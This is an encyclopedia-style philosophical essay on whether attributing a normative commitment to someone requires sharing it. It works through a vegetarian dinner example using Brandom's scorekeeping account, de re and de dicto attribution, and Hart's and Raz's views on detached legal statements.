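# Whether attributing a normative commitment to another agent requires sharing that commitment

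## What it means to attribute, undertake and share a commitment

To attribute a normative commitment to another agent is to take that agent to be bound to do something, or to hold something true. People routinely attribute commitments that they do not have themselves. Philosophers of law, language and mind disagree about how much the attributor must have in common with the other agent.

Ana, a vegetarian, and her friend Ben, who eats meat, are at a dinner. Ben knows that the stew being served contains beef, and he tells the host, "Ana must not eat that." He then takes a large portion himself. What does Ben have to accept about Ana, meat and norms in general for his remark to be true and for him to understand what he is saying? The example adapts one by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in McBride's *Detached Statements* (2017). Raz's speaker warns a vegetarian friend off a dish at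 a dinner party while believing that the meat in it gives the friend no reason to refuse. Raz called this kind of remark a detached statement. Ben talks about Ana rather than to her, so his remark attributes a commitment to her without also advising her.

If attributing a commitment required sharing it, people who disagree deeply about morals or religion could not correctly state what the other side is bound to do, and an anthropologist could describe a foreign society's norms only by adopting them. An artificial agent with no commitments of its own would also be unable to attribute any to the people who use it.

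### What kind of thing a commitment is

A commitment, in the sense that matters for Ben's remark, is a normative standing: Ana is bound to do something, or to hold something true, and others can properly criticise her if she neglects it. (Kazemi, in *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments*, sets aside another everyday sense, in which a committed person is simply a determined or dedicated one. Ana may be a half-hearted vegetarian and bound all the same.)

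This standing is different from a pattern in what she eats. *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance* compared what 15,489 people in a national survey of 2007–2010 called themselves with what they reported eating. Only 2.2% considered themselves vegetarian, but 14.28% had reported no meat or fish in their first 24-hour food recall. One day's food is weak evidence of a person's habits, so part of that gap comes from the measure. Conversely, in *The Netherlands Cohort Study*, half of the self-described vegetarians reported on a food questionnaire that they ate meat, though very little, at about the rate of people who eat it one day a week. Some of them may have meant by "vegetarian" only that they seldom eat meat. Others presumably hold the commitment and sometimes lapse, whereas departing from a mere regularity is not a lapse. If Ben happens not to have eaten meat on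 a Tuesday for years and then orders a steak on a Tuesday, he has broken a pattern but done nothing that anyone can hold against him.

A commitment also differs from a desire. Ana may long for the stew and still be just as bound by her commitment. Chang (2013) makes this point in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* about commitments to people and personal projects, which are not quite the same kind as Ana's, but the point applies to hers too. One of Chang's examples is a middle-aged man who is committed to his morning callisthenics even though he has no desire to exercise. She also argues that a person can become committed to something by deciding to, but can't come to want something just by deciding to.

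A commitment is harder to separate from an obligation that holds whatever the person has done or said. If everybody has a duty to help people in need, Ana has that duty without having done anything to acquire it, and she can't lose it by changing her mind. Liberman and Schroeder (2015), in *Commitment*, use a general duty of beneficence to make this contrast. The commitments they discuss depend on some state or activity of the agent, and the agent can escape them. Someone who believes that everything in the Bible is true, and that according to the Bible the creation took six days, is committed to believing in a six-day creation. If he stops believing that everything in the Bible is true, he no longer has that commitment. While a commitment lasts, though, it is strict, in that a person who fails to do what she is committed to doing is open to criticism even if what she did instead was better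 on the whole. Ana might do the right thing by eating the stew to avoid hurting an elderly host's feelings, and still be open to criticism for it.

Commitments vary in how easily a person can get out of them. Kazemi counts intentions as looser commitments than promises, because a person can usually drop an intention without being criticised. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, uses "commitment" for an obligation to another person from which one keeps the power to release oneself. Ana's vegetarianism, as most people would imagine it, is a looser commitment. She can give it up, though she may be teased. It would be stricter if she had promised her dying mother never to eat meat.

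Philosophers disagree about whether a commitment is a kind of obligation. Liberman and Schroeder conclude that it is an obligation a person imposes on herself. Kazemi, replying to the general idea rather than to them in particular, argues that a commitment explains the obligation and so cannot be the same thing. A man ought to meet his friend because he promised to, not the other way round. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, distinguishes the two on logical grounds. Whatever a person is obliged to do she is also permitted to do, but she can be committed to something without being entitled to it, that is, without having any justification for it. His example is someone who is committed to killing his neighbour because he said he would, but who seems to have no reason to do it. Laurier also doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If he were right, Ben's attribution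 would be a plain description of Ana, like a remark about her height, and there would be little left to ask about sharing. But people criticise one another for breaking commitments, and think themselves right to, which is a fairly good reason to keep treating the notion as normative.

On all these accounts, what binds Ana begins with something about her. Rothwell (2025), in a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, disagrees and argues that a real commitment need not be self-imposed. Constitutions are a natural example, because one generation binds the next. This dispute does not affect Ana's case, since nobody imposed vegetarianism on her.

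### Attributing, undertaking, acknowledging, endorsing

Much of this vocabulary comes from Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game in which each speaker keeps score of what everyone is committed and entitled to.

To attribute a commitment is to take or treat someone as bound by it. Ben does this when he warns the host, and he could have done it silently by passing the stew past Ana to the next guest. To undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to treat one as bound, as Ana did when she told her friends that she had given up meat. To acknowledge a commitment is to treat oneself as bound by it, as Ana does when she lets the stew go by and looks for the lentils. To endorse a norm is to accept that it does bind the people it is supposed to bind. Ana endorses the norm against eating animals if she thinks it binds people, herself included. Ben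 does not endorse it, because he thinks it binds no one.

Any of these can occur without the others. Ben may wrongly attribute a commitment to a guest who merely dislikes beef. Ana may have undertaken her commitment but, after a long evening, fail to acknowledge it. She may also keep acknowledging it out of loyalty to an old vow, long after she has stopped believing that eating meat is wrong, in which case she acknowledges the commitment without endorsing the norm behind it.

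Two features of "undertaking" complicate the definition. First, it need not be deliberate. Kazemi points out that a person who opens her eyes comes to believe many things without choosing to, and is then responsible for defending those beliefs and living with what follows from them. Second, it may not need an audience. A promise fails if the other person never hears of it, but Chang holds that one can commit to a project, or even to Brad Pitt, alone in one's living room. The definition can accommodate these private commitments if "appropriate for others" means what would be appropriate if they knew.

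### Three statements about Ana

It is easy to slide between these sentences:

- Ana thinks she is bound.
- Ana has bound herself.
- Ana really is bound.

"Ana thinks she is bound" describes a belief, which may be mistaken. Perhaps her sister swore off meat, and Ana misremembers. "Ana has bound herself" means that she took a step and that, as a result, others may now hold her to it. "Ana really is bound" is more about the norm than about Ana's history. It means the norm against eating meat has authority over her, so she ought to leave the stew alone.

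A person can think he is bound to do something without committing himself to doing it. Kazemi's example is a smoker who comes to accept that he ought to stop. He has recognised an obligation, but he must do something more to commit himself to stopping.

Ben can accept that Ana thinks she is bound, since he has often watched her turn down stew. He can also accept that she has bound herself, since he was there when she announced it and would think it fair if another friend reproached her for eating a bacon sandwich. None of this obliges him to believe that eating beef is wrong, for Ana or for anyone else. Philosophers constantly take up Ben's position towards one another, as Liberman and Schroeder observe. A critic shows that an opponent's premises commit her to a conclusion that both agree she should not believe, and hopes that she will drop a premise. The critic sincerely attributes the commitment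 to her while denying that she ought to believe the conclusion.

Kazemi holds that undertaking a commitment creates an obligation, so anyone who grants that Ana has bound herself must also grant that she really is bound, at least in a weak sense. Kazemi quotes Alan Millar on intentions, which a person can discharge either by doing what is necessary or by giving the intention up. If Ana's vegetarianism works the same way, she can meet her obligation by ceasing to be a vegetarian before she eats meat. She could not meet a stronger obligation, one that truly forbade her to eat animals, in that way. Ben can therefore accept that Ana has the weak obligation and deny that she has the strong one without contradicting himself.

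The strong claim can also hold when the other two do not. If strict vegetarians are right that nobody may eat animals, Ben is bound not to eat them, even though he does not think so and has never done anything to take on that commitment.

When Ben says "Ana must not eat that", his words alone do not determine which of the three statements he is making. Raz thought that a speaker can use such words without accepting the norm, but *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* argues that Raz's own examples raise problems for this idea.

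### Five things that Ben might have to share

Whether Ben speaks as an observer or a participant matters as well as what he believes. An observer describes a practice from outside it, while a participant makes assessments within it and answers to those that others make. One person can observe one practice and participate in another. Ben is an observer of vegetarianism. He knows what vegetarians avoid and what they reproach each other for, but none of them reproaches him for breaking the vow, because he never took it. (McBride discusses a purer case, also from Raz, in which a Catholic expert in Rabbinical law tells an Orthodox Jewish friend what his religion requires.) But Ben is a participant in the wider practice of holding friends to their word. He would complain if Ana broke a promise to him, and he expects her to complain if he breaks one to her. His remark could come from either position.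 If he makes it to the host, it may be no more than a report. If he said it to Ana with a raised eyebrow as she reached for the beef, it would be closer to a reproach.

The demand that Ben "share" Ana's commitment can therefore mean several things, of which five have serious defenders or at least serious consequences:

1. Ben is bound by the same commitment himself, so that only a vegetarian could properly say what he says.
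2. Ben accepts that the norm has authority over Ana, whether or not it has any over him.
3. Ben agrees with Ana on most other matters and reasons by roughly the same standards.
4. Ben holds the values behind the concepts that Ana uses. When she calls the meat trade cruel, he would have to care about the things that the word condemns.
5. Ben takes part in some practice in which people hold one another to norms, though it need not be hers.

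A person can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A monk who eats no meat as a discipline is bound to the same abstinence as Ana but may not care about animals. A former vegetarian who has gone back to eating chicken for her health may share all of Ana's values but no longer be bound to abstain. An adult can accept that a school's rules have authority over its pupils without thinking they apply to her. Ben and Ana may agree about nearly everything, including what counts as a good argument, and still disagree about eating beef.

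The conditions also apply to different stages of what Ben does, so attribution may require one without requiring the others. Whether he must be bound by the norm himself, or must accept its authority over Ana, depends largely on what his remark asserts and so on what would make it true. Agreement on other matters is relevant earlier, when Ben works out what Ana believes and has undertaken. His only evidence is her words and conduct, and he can hardly interpret them without assuming that she mostly makes sense. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the method of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, begins from such an assumption. Holding Ana's values bears on understanding what she means. A stranger with a list of forbidden ingredients could predict all of her dinners and might still not grasp what she means by "cruel".

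Taking part in a practice of norms bears on whether an agent has attributed a commitment at all. A caterer's computer program can print a warning beside Ana's name on every menu without ever having held anyone to anything. Perhaps the program attributes a commitment to her, or perhaps only the caterer does and uses the program to keep notes. Learning more about vegetarianism would not help decide which.

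## Keeping a separate record of what each person is committed to

After the stew, the host passes round a bowl of sweets. Ana rejects all food from slaughtered animals, but she believes these sweets contain none and reaches for one. Ben believes they contain gelatine from slaughtered pigs. He thinks, "She must not eat those," but takes two himself. He has combined a norm he does not accept with a belief about the ingredients that Ana does not hold. Brandom's account of conversation in *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains how Ben can do this without confusing her views with his own.

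### How scorekeeping works

In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom explains that a person who makes a claim authorizes others to use it as a premise and takes on a responsibility to justify it if properly challenged. Her listeners keep track of both, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The term is David Lewis's, though Loeffler (2013) notes in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism* that the two philosophers mean different things by it. Each person in a conversation keeps a separate record for every speaker, including himself, and there is no shared record.

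Suppose Ana says, "There's nothing from a slaughtered animal in these sweets." Put as a procedure, Ben's scorekeeping has four steps:

1. He enters the claim in Ana's record as something she acknowledges.
2. He enters what follows from it, for instance that the sweets contain no beef fat, even if beef fat has never crossed her mind.
3. He strikes out any entitlement that the claim excludes. If Ana said a minute ago that the sweets contain lard, she can't be entitled to both claims.
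4. He decides whether to enter the claim in his own record as well.

Nobody does this consciously, or always in this order. But the steps are distinct, and a person can get one right and another wrong.

Because of the second step, Ana can have commitments that she doesn't know about. Brandom thinks the word "believe" covers both what people take themselves to believe and what their beliefs commit them to, so he prefers to talk about commitments. He remarks that he doesn't "officially believe in beliefs".

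The third step needs care. Brandom defines two claims as incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. Laurier points out that, taken literally, this means a person committed to both claims is entitled to neither, which Brandom does not intend. Under Laurier's correction, Ana loses her entitlement to one claim only if she is both committed and entitled to the other. If she has read the packet carefully and was only guessing about the lard, she keeps her entitlement to the claim that the sweets contain nothing from a slaughtered animal and loses her entitlement to the claim about lard.

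Ben could complete the first three steps and still refuse the fourth. Brandom holds that understanding a claim means knowing how it changes the score, that is, what to attribute to the speaker in response. Ben can know this about Ana's claim and still think the claim is false.

So far Ben has said nothing aloud. If he tells the host, "Ana believes there's no meat in those," he makes his attribution explicit and also undertakes a commitment of his own, to the claim that Ana believes this. If she was joking, he is wrong and the host can correct him. So Ben always commits himself to something when he describes Ana's commitments, but not necessarily to what she is committed to.

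### What Ben records about the sweets

Ben's books on the two of them might look like this:

| | What Ana acknowledges | What Ben records as following for Ana | What Ben records for himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm | She is not to eat food from slaughtered animals. | She is not to eat gelatine from slaughtered animals. | He accepts no such norm. |
| The ingredients | The sweets contain nothing from slaughtered animals. | The sweets contain no gelatine from slaughtered animals. | The sweets contain gelatine from slaughtered animals. |
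| Eating the sweets | She may eat them. | She is not to eat them. | He may eat them. |

Ana would agree to most of the middle column as soon as anyone asked her. She would accept that her principle rules out gelatine from slaughtered animals, and that if the sweets contain nothing from such animals, they contain no such gelatine. But the entry that she is not to eat the sweets doesn't follow from anything she acknowledges, and her own premises imply the opposite. Ben derives that entry by combining her norm with his belief about the ingredients.

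It seems fair to hold Ana to a conclusion that rests on somebody else's belief, because her norm, as she understands it, is about what is in the food and not about what she thinks is in it. If Ben told her about the gelatine and she believed him, she would put the sweet down, and she might be upset about the one she had already eaten. She would hardly say that the first sweet had been fine because she hadn't known. She isn't to blame for her mistake, and Brandom allows for this by saying that a person should acknowledge a commitment of this kind "only in a much weaker sense of 'should'".

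No entry about Ana depends on Ben's rejection of the norm. If he changed his mind about the gelatine, he would have to cross out "She is not to eat them". If he became a vegetarian, he would have to rewrite his own column but not hers.

Ben may also be wrong about the gelatine. Suppose a third guest, Carla, knows that the sweets are set with pectin, which comes from fruit. She will record that Ana is free to eat them and that Ben believes Ana is bound not to. No neutral record settles the matter. Brandom accepts the natural view that Ana's real commitments are those that follow when one adds true premises to her own. But he adds that every scorekeeper will want to say this, and each has a slightly different view of which premises are true.

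This raises a difficulty about where commitments come from. According to Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Brandom thinks people's commitments and entitlements arise from how they treat one another as committed or entitled, much as the moves open to a player depend on the state of the game. That may fully explain some norms, such as how to greet people, because whatever everybody agrees on is correct. But everybody at the table could be wrong about the sweets. Lauer thinks an adequate theory must allow for such errors, and he finds the key to Brandom's treatment of them only in the last chapter of the book.

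### De dicto and de re attribution

Ben can describe Ana's position in two ways. In a de dicto attribution he says what she is committed to in terms that she would accept. In a de re attribution he uses terms that he takes to be true, whether or not she would accept them. Brandom marks the difference with the words "that" and "of":

- Ana believes that these sweets are free of slaughtered animals.
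- Ana believes of some sweets made with pig gelatine that they are free of slaughtered animals.

Both can be true, and neither makes Ana look foolish. But saying that Ana believes that sweets made with pig gelatine are free of slaughtered animals would accuse her of an obvious contradiction. Brandom gives the example of a sly prosecutor who says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney protests that he believes only that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that he has proved the man to be a pathological liar. They disagree about the man, not about whether liars make good witnesses. A fair prosecutor would have said that the attorney believes, of a pathological liar, that he is a trustworthy witness. That wording would make the attorney responsible only for calling the man trustworthy, while the prosecutor would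 be responsible for calling him a pathological liar.

Brandom gives a rule for reporting what another person claims. Suppose Ben records that Ana acknowledges the claim that F(t), where t names a thing and F is what she says about it. Ben can report de dicto that Ana claims that F(t). If he also accepts that t is the same thing as t′, he can report de re that Ana claims of t′ that it is F, even if she doesn't know that t and t′ are the same. For example, let t be "the sweets in the bowl" and t′ be "the sweets the host bought at the petrol station". Even if Ana has never heard about the petrol station, Ben can say of the sweets bought there that she thinks they contain no gelatine. He has changed the description without giving her a new belief. For Brandom, the two forms are two ways of specifying one belief, the first from Ana's perspective and the second from Ben's.

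Intentions work in the same way. In another of Brandom's examples, Nicole intends to shoot a deer and believes of a cow that it is a deer. The de dicto description explains why she will pull the trigger, and the de re description explains why she will shoot a cow. Similarly, Ana intends to eat a harmless sweet, and she intends of a piece of pig gelatine that she eat it. Someone needs the first description to predict what she will reach for and the second to predict what she will later regret.

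Ben's "She must not eat those" is therefore a de re attribution. He takes the norm from Ana's record and the ingredients from his own, and says of those sweets that she is committed to not eating them.

Attributors can put their own norms, as well as their factual beliefs, into the de re part. Suppose that Vera, a strict vegetarian at the same table, says, "Ben is about to eat something that nobody ought to eat." Ben would not describe his intention this way. Vera attributes to him the intention to eat the stew, and she alone is responsible for the claim that nobody ought to eat it.

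Scare quotes do the reverse. Brandom imagines a politician who says that patriotic freedom fighters liberated a village. Her opponent answers that those "patriotic freedom fighters" massacred the entire population. He makes the accusation himself but leaves her responsible for the flattering name. Ben could similarly ask the host to pass the "murder", using Vera's word for the stew without accepting what it implies.

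### "Ana believes" and "Ana knows"

On one traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Brandom recasts this as a description of what a scorekeeper does in treating someone as a knower. To treat Ana as knowing that eating meat is wrong, Ben must:

- attribute to her a commitment to the claim that eating meat is wrong, which corresponds to belief;
- attribute to her an entitlement to that commitment, which corresponds to justification;
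- undertake the same commitment himself, which corresponds to truth.

When Ben, who eats meat, says "Ana believes that eating meat is wrong," he only attributes a commitment to her. If he says "Ana has good grounds for believing that eating meat is wrong," he also attributes an entitlement to that commitment. He can say both without agreeing with her, since he might think that she has read widely and argued honestly but still reached a false conclusion. But if he says that she knows eating meat is wrong, he also commits himself to the claim that it is wrong, and that claim applies to everyone who eats meat, including him.

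In this case, attribution does require sharing because of the verb. "Realises" and "has discovered" have the same effect, while "thinks" and "maintains" do not. What follows the verb also matters. Ben can say, "Ana knows that she has promised her sister to give up meat," without sharing her commitment, because he only has to agree that she made the promise. If he says that Ana mistakenly believes that eating meat is wrong, he undertakes a commitment that conflicts with hers.

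Brandom concludes from this analysis that when Ben calls Ana's claim true, he is endorsing it, not describing a further property it has besides her believing it and having grounds for it. Brandom thinks philosophers who overlook this confuse attributing a commitment with undertaking one. That view of truth is controversial, and many philosophers also doubt that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. But Ben's difficulty with "knows" doesn't depend on how either dispute is resolved, because it arises whenever knowledge requires truth, as it does on almost every analysis.

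### Three kinds of "ought"

Ana's commitment is mainly a commitment to act, and "ought" raises complications that "believes" does not. Brandom (1998) compares three pieces of practical reasoning in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*. In the first, only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I open it. In the second, I am a bank employee going to work, so I put on a necktie. In the third, repeating some gossip would hurt somebody to no purpose, so I keep quiet.

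Brandom argues that each of these inferences is good as it stands, though many philosophers would say that each leaves out a premise, such as "I want to stay dry" or "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties". For him, "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" is complete, just as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is. The first inference would fail for someone who wanted to sing and dance in the rain, but new information can also spoil ordinary reasoning about facts. A dry, well-made match will light if I strike it, though not if somebody has pumped the oxygen out of the room, and nobody concludes that "there is oxygen in the room" was a hidden premise. On this view, people use words like "prefer", "obliged" and "ought" to say openly that they treat a certain pattern of reasoning as good, or that somebody else does, and not to supply a missing premise.

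The three patterns differ in who falls under them:

| Pattern | Brandom's example | For whom the attributor endorses the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Opening an umbrella to stay dry | Anyone to whom he attributes the preference |
| Institutional role | Wearing a necktie to work at a bank | Anyone who, in his own view, holds the role |
| Unconditional "ought" | Not repeating harmful gossip | Everyone, himself included |

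An attributor who accepts the umbrella inference for a particular person will also accept that she should stand under an awning or stay in the car if that is the only way for her to keep dry. By treating all these inferences as good for her, he implicitly attributes to her a preference for staying dry. The necktie inference depends on what the attributor takes the facts about the person's job to be, not on what she wants or acknowledges. It can hold even for a bank employee who is in no position to see that she has a reason to wear a tie. The gossip inference holds for everyone if it holds for anyone, regardless of job or preference.

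Ben could understand Ana's abstinence in any of these ways. If he thinks of it as a taste, he endorses "There's beef in it, so she should leave it" for her as he would endorse "There's coriander in it, so she should leave it" for a friend who hates coriander. If she belongs to a vegetarian society whose rules forbid gelatine, he needs only to believe that she is a member, even if she has forgotten renewing her subscription. The inference doesn't apply to him in either case. But if he endorses it for her as an unconditional "ought", he endorses it for himself too, and he should stop eating the dish.

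Ana may well regard it as unconditional, and Ben can record this without agreeing. He would then be attributing to her an endorsement of the pattern, rather than endorsing the pattern for her. Brandom's thesis allows for both, since he says that normative words express endorsements that the speaker either attributes or acknowledges. He also says that an attributor need not endorse the entitlement that prudential or institutional reasons provide, so Ben can explain the clerk's necktie by the bank's rules while thinking the rules are silly. One odd result is that Ben's record of Ana's commitments now includes the claim that Ben ought not to eat the stew, which he can record accurately without accepting it himself.

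Brandom connects this with the difference between "should" and "shall". When Ana says, "I shall leave the stew," she acknowledges a commitment, and in a competent agent such an acknowledgement normally leads to action. When Ben says, "She should leave the stew," he attributes one. Ana can also attribute a commitment to herself. She may say, "I should stop," while eating a bacon sandwich, and go on eating. Brandom explains weakness of will as a case where this self-attribution does not affect her conduct as an acknowledgement would. If he is right, a person can attribute a practical commitment to herself without acknowledging it.

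Brandom complains that followers of Hume try to turn every reason for action into the first pattern, and followers of Kant into the third. If every "ought" rested on a preference, as in the first pattern, an "ought" that Ben endorsed for Ana would bind him only if he shared the preference. If every "ought" were unconditional, as in the third, he could never endorse one for her alone. Brandom offers the three patterns as examples rather than a complete list, and it seems sensible to allow for more than one.

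### Does Ben record the commitment that Ana actually has?

All this assumes that Ben can record Ana's commitments correctly, and Brandom's theory of meaning makes that look doubtful. On his theory, the content of a claim depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. What follows from a claim depends on what else a person believes. Ana knows that some hard cheeses are made with rennet from the stomachs of slaughtered calves, so she refuses those cheeses because of her norm. Ben has never heard of rennet, so he sees no connection between her norm and cheese. If the consequences are part of the content, the norm Ben writes in her record isn't quite the one she holds.

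The problem is widespread, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore raised this kind of objection in 1992 against holism, the view that the meaning of each sentence depends on its connections with many others. Loeffler sets out a version aimed at Brandom. If speakers always draw somewhat different inferences from a sentence, they never quite share an understanding of it, and they talk past each other. But people plainly do understand each other most of the time, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false.

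Brandom replies that people can communicate without giving a sentence the same significance. He accepts that a sentence may mean something different when Ana says it than when Ben does. Ben needs to be able to move between the two perspectives. He must find a sentence of his own that captures what Ana is claiming, and be able to work out both what the claim commits her to and what it would commit him to. He does this by keeping a separate record of each person's commitments. Once Ana has turned down the cheese and explained why, Ben adds an entry about rennet to her record, but he need not stop eating cheese himself.

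De re attribution lets a listener identify what another person is talking about and use what that person says, despite a large difference in belief. Brandom imagines a shaman who says that people can prevent malaria by drinking a liquor distilled from the bark of a certain tree. A listener who can only repeat this may have no idea whether it is true. If he learns that the liquor is quinine, he can say that the shaman believes of quinine that it prevents malaria, and test the claim against everything else he knows about quinine. Likewise, a listener who learns that "the seventh god" is the sun can get useful information from the remark that the seventh god has just risen, though he would never put it that way himself.

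This is a good answer to the charge that Ben and Ana can only talk past each other. It is less clear that it shows that Ben is recording the same commitment Ana has. Brandom says that the two styles of attribution specify a single content from two perspectives. But he also says that any specification must come from some perspective, so nobody can check from a neutral standpoint that the two versions match. In practice, Ben checks by talking to Ana and watching what she eats. If she keeps surprising him, he has probably misunderstood her.

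Loeffler shows that the problem is at least smaller than Brandom sometimes makes it sound. Two people can accept very different claims and still treat the same inferences as good, in which case they understand their words in the same way. Ana thinks eating meat is wrong and Ben does not, but that alone is no evidence that they mean different things by "meat". If every moral disagreement changed the meanings of the words, Ben could not deny what Ana asserts. The case of rennet is harder because they do draw different inferences, and Loeffler expects such differences to be common.

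Loeffler's own criticism concerns "that" clauses. Brandom holds that, in a de dicto attribution, listeners interpret the words in the "that" clause as the believer understands them. Loeffler doubts that people normally do this, citing a 1979 argument by the philosopher Tyler Burge. In Loeffler's retelling, Bert has arthritis in his joints and wrongly thinks it has spread to his thighs. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he gives up the belief at once. Burge then imagines Twert, who is exactly like Bert in body, behaviour and experience up to that moment, but lives in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for an ailment of both joints and thighs. It seems true that Bert believed he had arthritis in his thighs but false that Twert did, because Twert was using a different concept. So what a person believes depends partly on how the experts around him use the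 words.

If Burge is right, a listener who hears "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his joints" gives "arthritis" its ordinary meaning, even if she knows that Bert has odd ideas about it, so the sentence does not convey those ideas. Suppose that Ana, in the sweets example, has confused gelatine with agar, which comes from seaweed, and says that gelatine is fine. On Burge's view, Ben can truly report that Ana believes that gelatine is fine, and the word refers to what everybody else calls gelatine. The host might then serve her pork jelly. To prevent this, Ben would have to add a sentence explaining her mistake. Loeffler concludes that Brandom misdescribes how people interpret such reports, and that switching between "that" and "of" does not by itself reveal how two people understand a word.

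This criticism counts against Brandom's account of "that" clauses, but not against his distinction between attributing a commitment and undertaking it. It also suggests another answer to the worry about holism. Ana and Ben may be able to talk about the same norm because they speak the same language and defer to the same butchers and food chemists. They must share this much, but Ben can do so without being a vegetarian.

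### Whether the entries in the record are normative

Laurier's doubt about whether "commitment" is a normative notion applies to the middle column of Ben's table. Brandom wants to explain why one claim entails another by saying that nobody can be committed to the first without being committed to the second. For example, nobody can be committed to the sky's being red without being committed to its not being blue. Laurier questions whether this "cannot" expresses a norm, since people can violate norms. On Brandom's account, a person who had the first commitment without the second would be impossible rather than irrational.

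Being committed to a claim is not a reason to believe it, or to believe what follows from it. "The sky is not blue" follows from "The sky is red," but not from "I am committed to the sky's being red." If commitment were a reason for belief, anyone could justify any belief just by already holding it.

Laurier locates the norm in what people acknowledge. Someone who acknowledges that the sky is red, and refuses to acknowledge that it is not blue, is being irrational. He therefore proposes to start from acknowledgements, and suggests that we may then have little need for the notion of commitment.

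On this version, the entry saying that Ana is not to eat the sweets has much less force. Ana acknowledges the norm but not that the sweets contain gelatine, so she isn't being irrational when she reaches into the bowl. Laurier is unsure whether a person is rationally required to draw conclusions even from her own unacknowledged commitments, and here one of the premises is Ben's. If Ben told her about the gelatine and she believed him, she would be open to criticism for keeping her norm and eating the sweet anyway.

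That seems a fair description of Ana. But Laurier's argument does not show that commitments aren't normative. Someone who owes ten pounds necessarily owes at least five, and this isn't a rule that debtors could break. Debts are still normative, because people can fail to pay them. Similarly, one commitment may automatically bring another with it, and Ana may still fail to live up to either. Laurier does show that Brandom has not explained how commitments are connected with reasons, and so has not explained why it matters whether anyone lives up to them. Laurier describes his aim as clarification rather than criticism.

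On either version, Ben has to judge what follows from what. As Brandom puts it, taking one claim to entail another means treating anyone committed to the first as committed to the second. When Ben writes "no gelatine from slaughtered animals" beside "no food from slaughtered animals", he holds Ana to a standard of reasoning that he accepts himself. On Laurier's version, he also needs a standard to judge what it would be irrational for her to deny. He can keep her rule about food out of his own record, but he has to rely on his own view of good reasoning to fill in hers.

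## Saying what a norm requires without accepting it

Ben can use his own standards of reasoning to work out what Ana's norm requires and still think that the norm binds nobody. But when he tells the host, "Ana must not eat that," he uses the same words a convinced vegetarian would use. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about what such a speaker is saying, because lawyers routinely talk this way, sometimes about laws they despise.

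### Recording a pattern and using a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished observers who record how a group regularly behaves from people who use its rules as standards for criticism. *Attitude and the Normativity of Law* (Kaplan, 2017) illustrates the difference with breakfast. Most people eat cereal with milk, and most eat it with a spoon. Anyone who has noticed the first pattern can predict that a friend will want the milk. If she pours orange juice over her cereal instead, she has done something unusual, but if she scoops the cereal up by hand, most people will think she has done something improper. They are then treating the use of a spoon as a standard, which Hart called taking the internal point of view, or "accepting" the rule. Someone who only records and predicts behavior takes the external point of view.

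Hart thought this attitude was part of what makes a pattern of behaviour a rule. On Kaplan's reading, a social rule exists if members of a group behave in a regular way and enough of them take the internal point of view towards that behaviour. If people began to reproach one another for eating cereal dry, there would be a rule requiring milk. Most individual laws don't need this support. Officials accept a master rule, the "rule of recognition", which determines what counts as law, and a law that passes its tests is valid even if people regularly ignore it.

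Living under a legal system is neither necessary nor sufficient for taking the internal point of view towards it, so the labels "internal" and "external" can mislead. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" lives under a legal system but takes the external point of view, because he cares about the law only for what may happen to him if he breaks it. A foreigner can take the internal point of view towards a system she has never lived under.

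Accepting a rule, in Hart's sense, also does not require thinking that the rule is good. He says that people may accept a legal system out of self-interest, out of habit or because they want to do as others do. Neil MacCormick and Richard Holton objected that anyone who sees a rule as giving reasons must also see moral reasons in its favour. Kaplan replies that they have confused reasons for having a rule with reasons that the rule supplies. A chess player can treat the rule about the queen as determining which moves are mistakes without having an opinion about whether queens ought to move that way. Ben does not accept Ana's norm even in this sense, because he never treats it as a reason for anyone to avoid the beef.

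Suppose a solicitor tells her client, "You must file by Friday." She isn't predicting that he will, because he files everything late, and she isn't necessarily endorsing the deadline, which she may think absurd. Carpentier's *Legal Statements* distinguishes two kinds of external statement, and hers doesn't seem to be either. A radical external statement describes behaviour, such as people in a certain country stopping at red lights. A moderate one reports that people accept a rule and criticise those who break it. The moderate kind is closer, but it would describe judges' attitudes, whereas the solicitor is talking about her client and his deadline. An anthropologist who writes that a widow in some village must not remarry within a year is in the same position.

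### Raz's detached statements

Raz introduced detached statements to fill this gap. When the meat-eater in his dinner-party example tells a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish," he is saying what ought to be done from a vegetarian's point of view, without stating that the friend has a reason to refuse the dish. A fellow vegetarian could use the same sentence to make a committed statement about what really ought to be done. The friend can tell which kind of statement he is hearing because he knows who is speaking.

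Raz used the idea to address a problem in legal theory, which *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law* (Mullins 2018) describes. Legal positivists hold that a law's validity depends on its source, not its merits. Yet lawyers describe even wicked laws with words like "ought", "duty" and "right", which people also use to make moral claims. If the words mean the same thing in both settings, it can seem that every valid law must have some moral force. Hart avoided this conclusion by saying that the words have different meanings in law and in morals. Earlier positivists such as Jeremy Bentham treated legal statements as plain descriptions of fact. Raz wanted to keep a single meaning without treating legal "ought" statements as reports about people. On his account, a lawyer who thinks an abortion ban is wicked can still tell a doctor that he has an obligation not to provide abortions, and use "obligation"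 in the same sense as someone making a moral claim.

A detached statement differs from "People here believe that one must" because one can be true while the other is false. Suppose everyone in Ana's vegetarian society believes members may eat the sweets, but the sweets contain gelatine. It is then true that people there believe members may eat them, although from a vegetarian's point of view members should not. Raz allowed for this by idealising the point of view. *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language* (Landay 2023) quotes his description of the "legal man", an imaginary person whose moral beliefs are identical with the law, who knows all the facts and who has worked out everything that follows.

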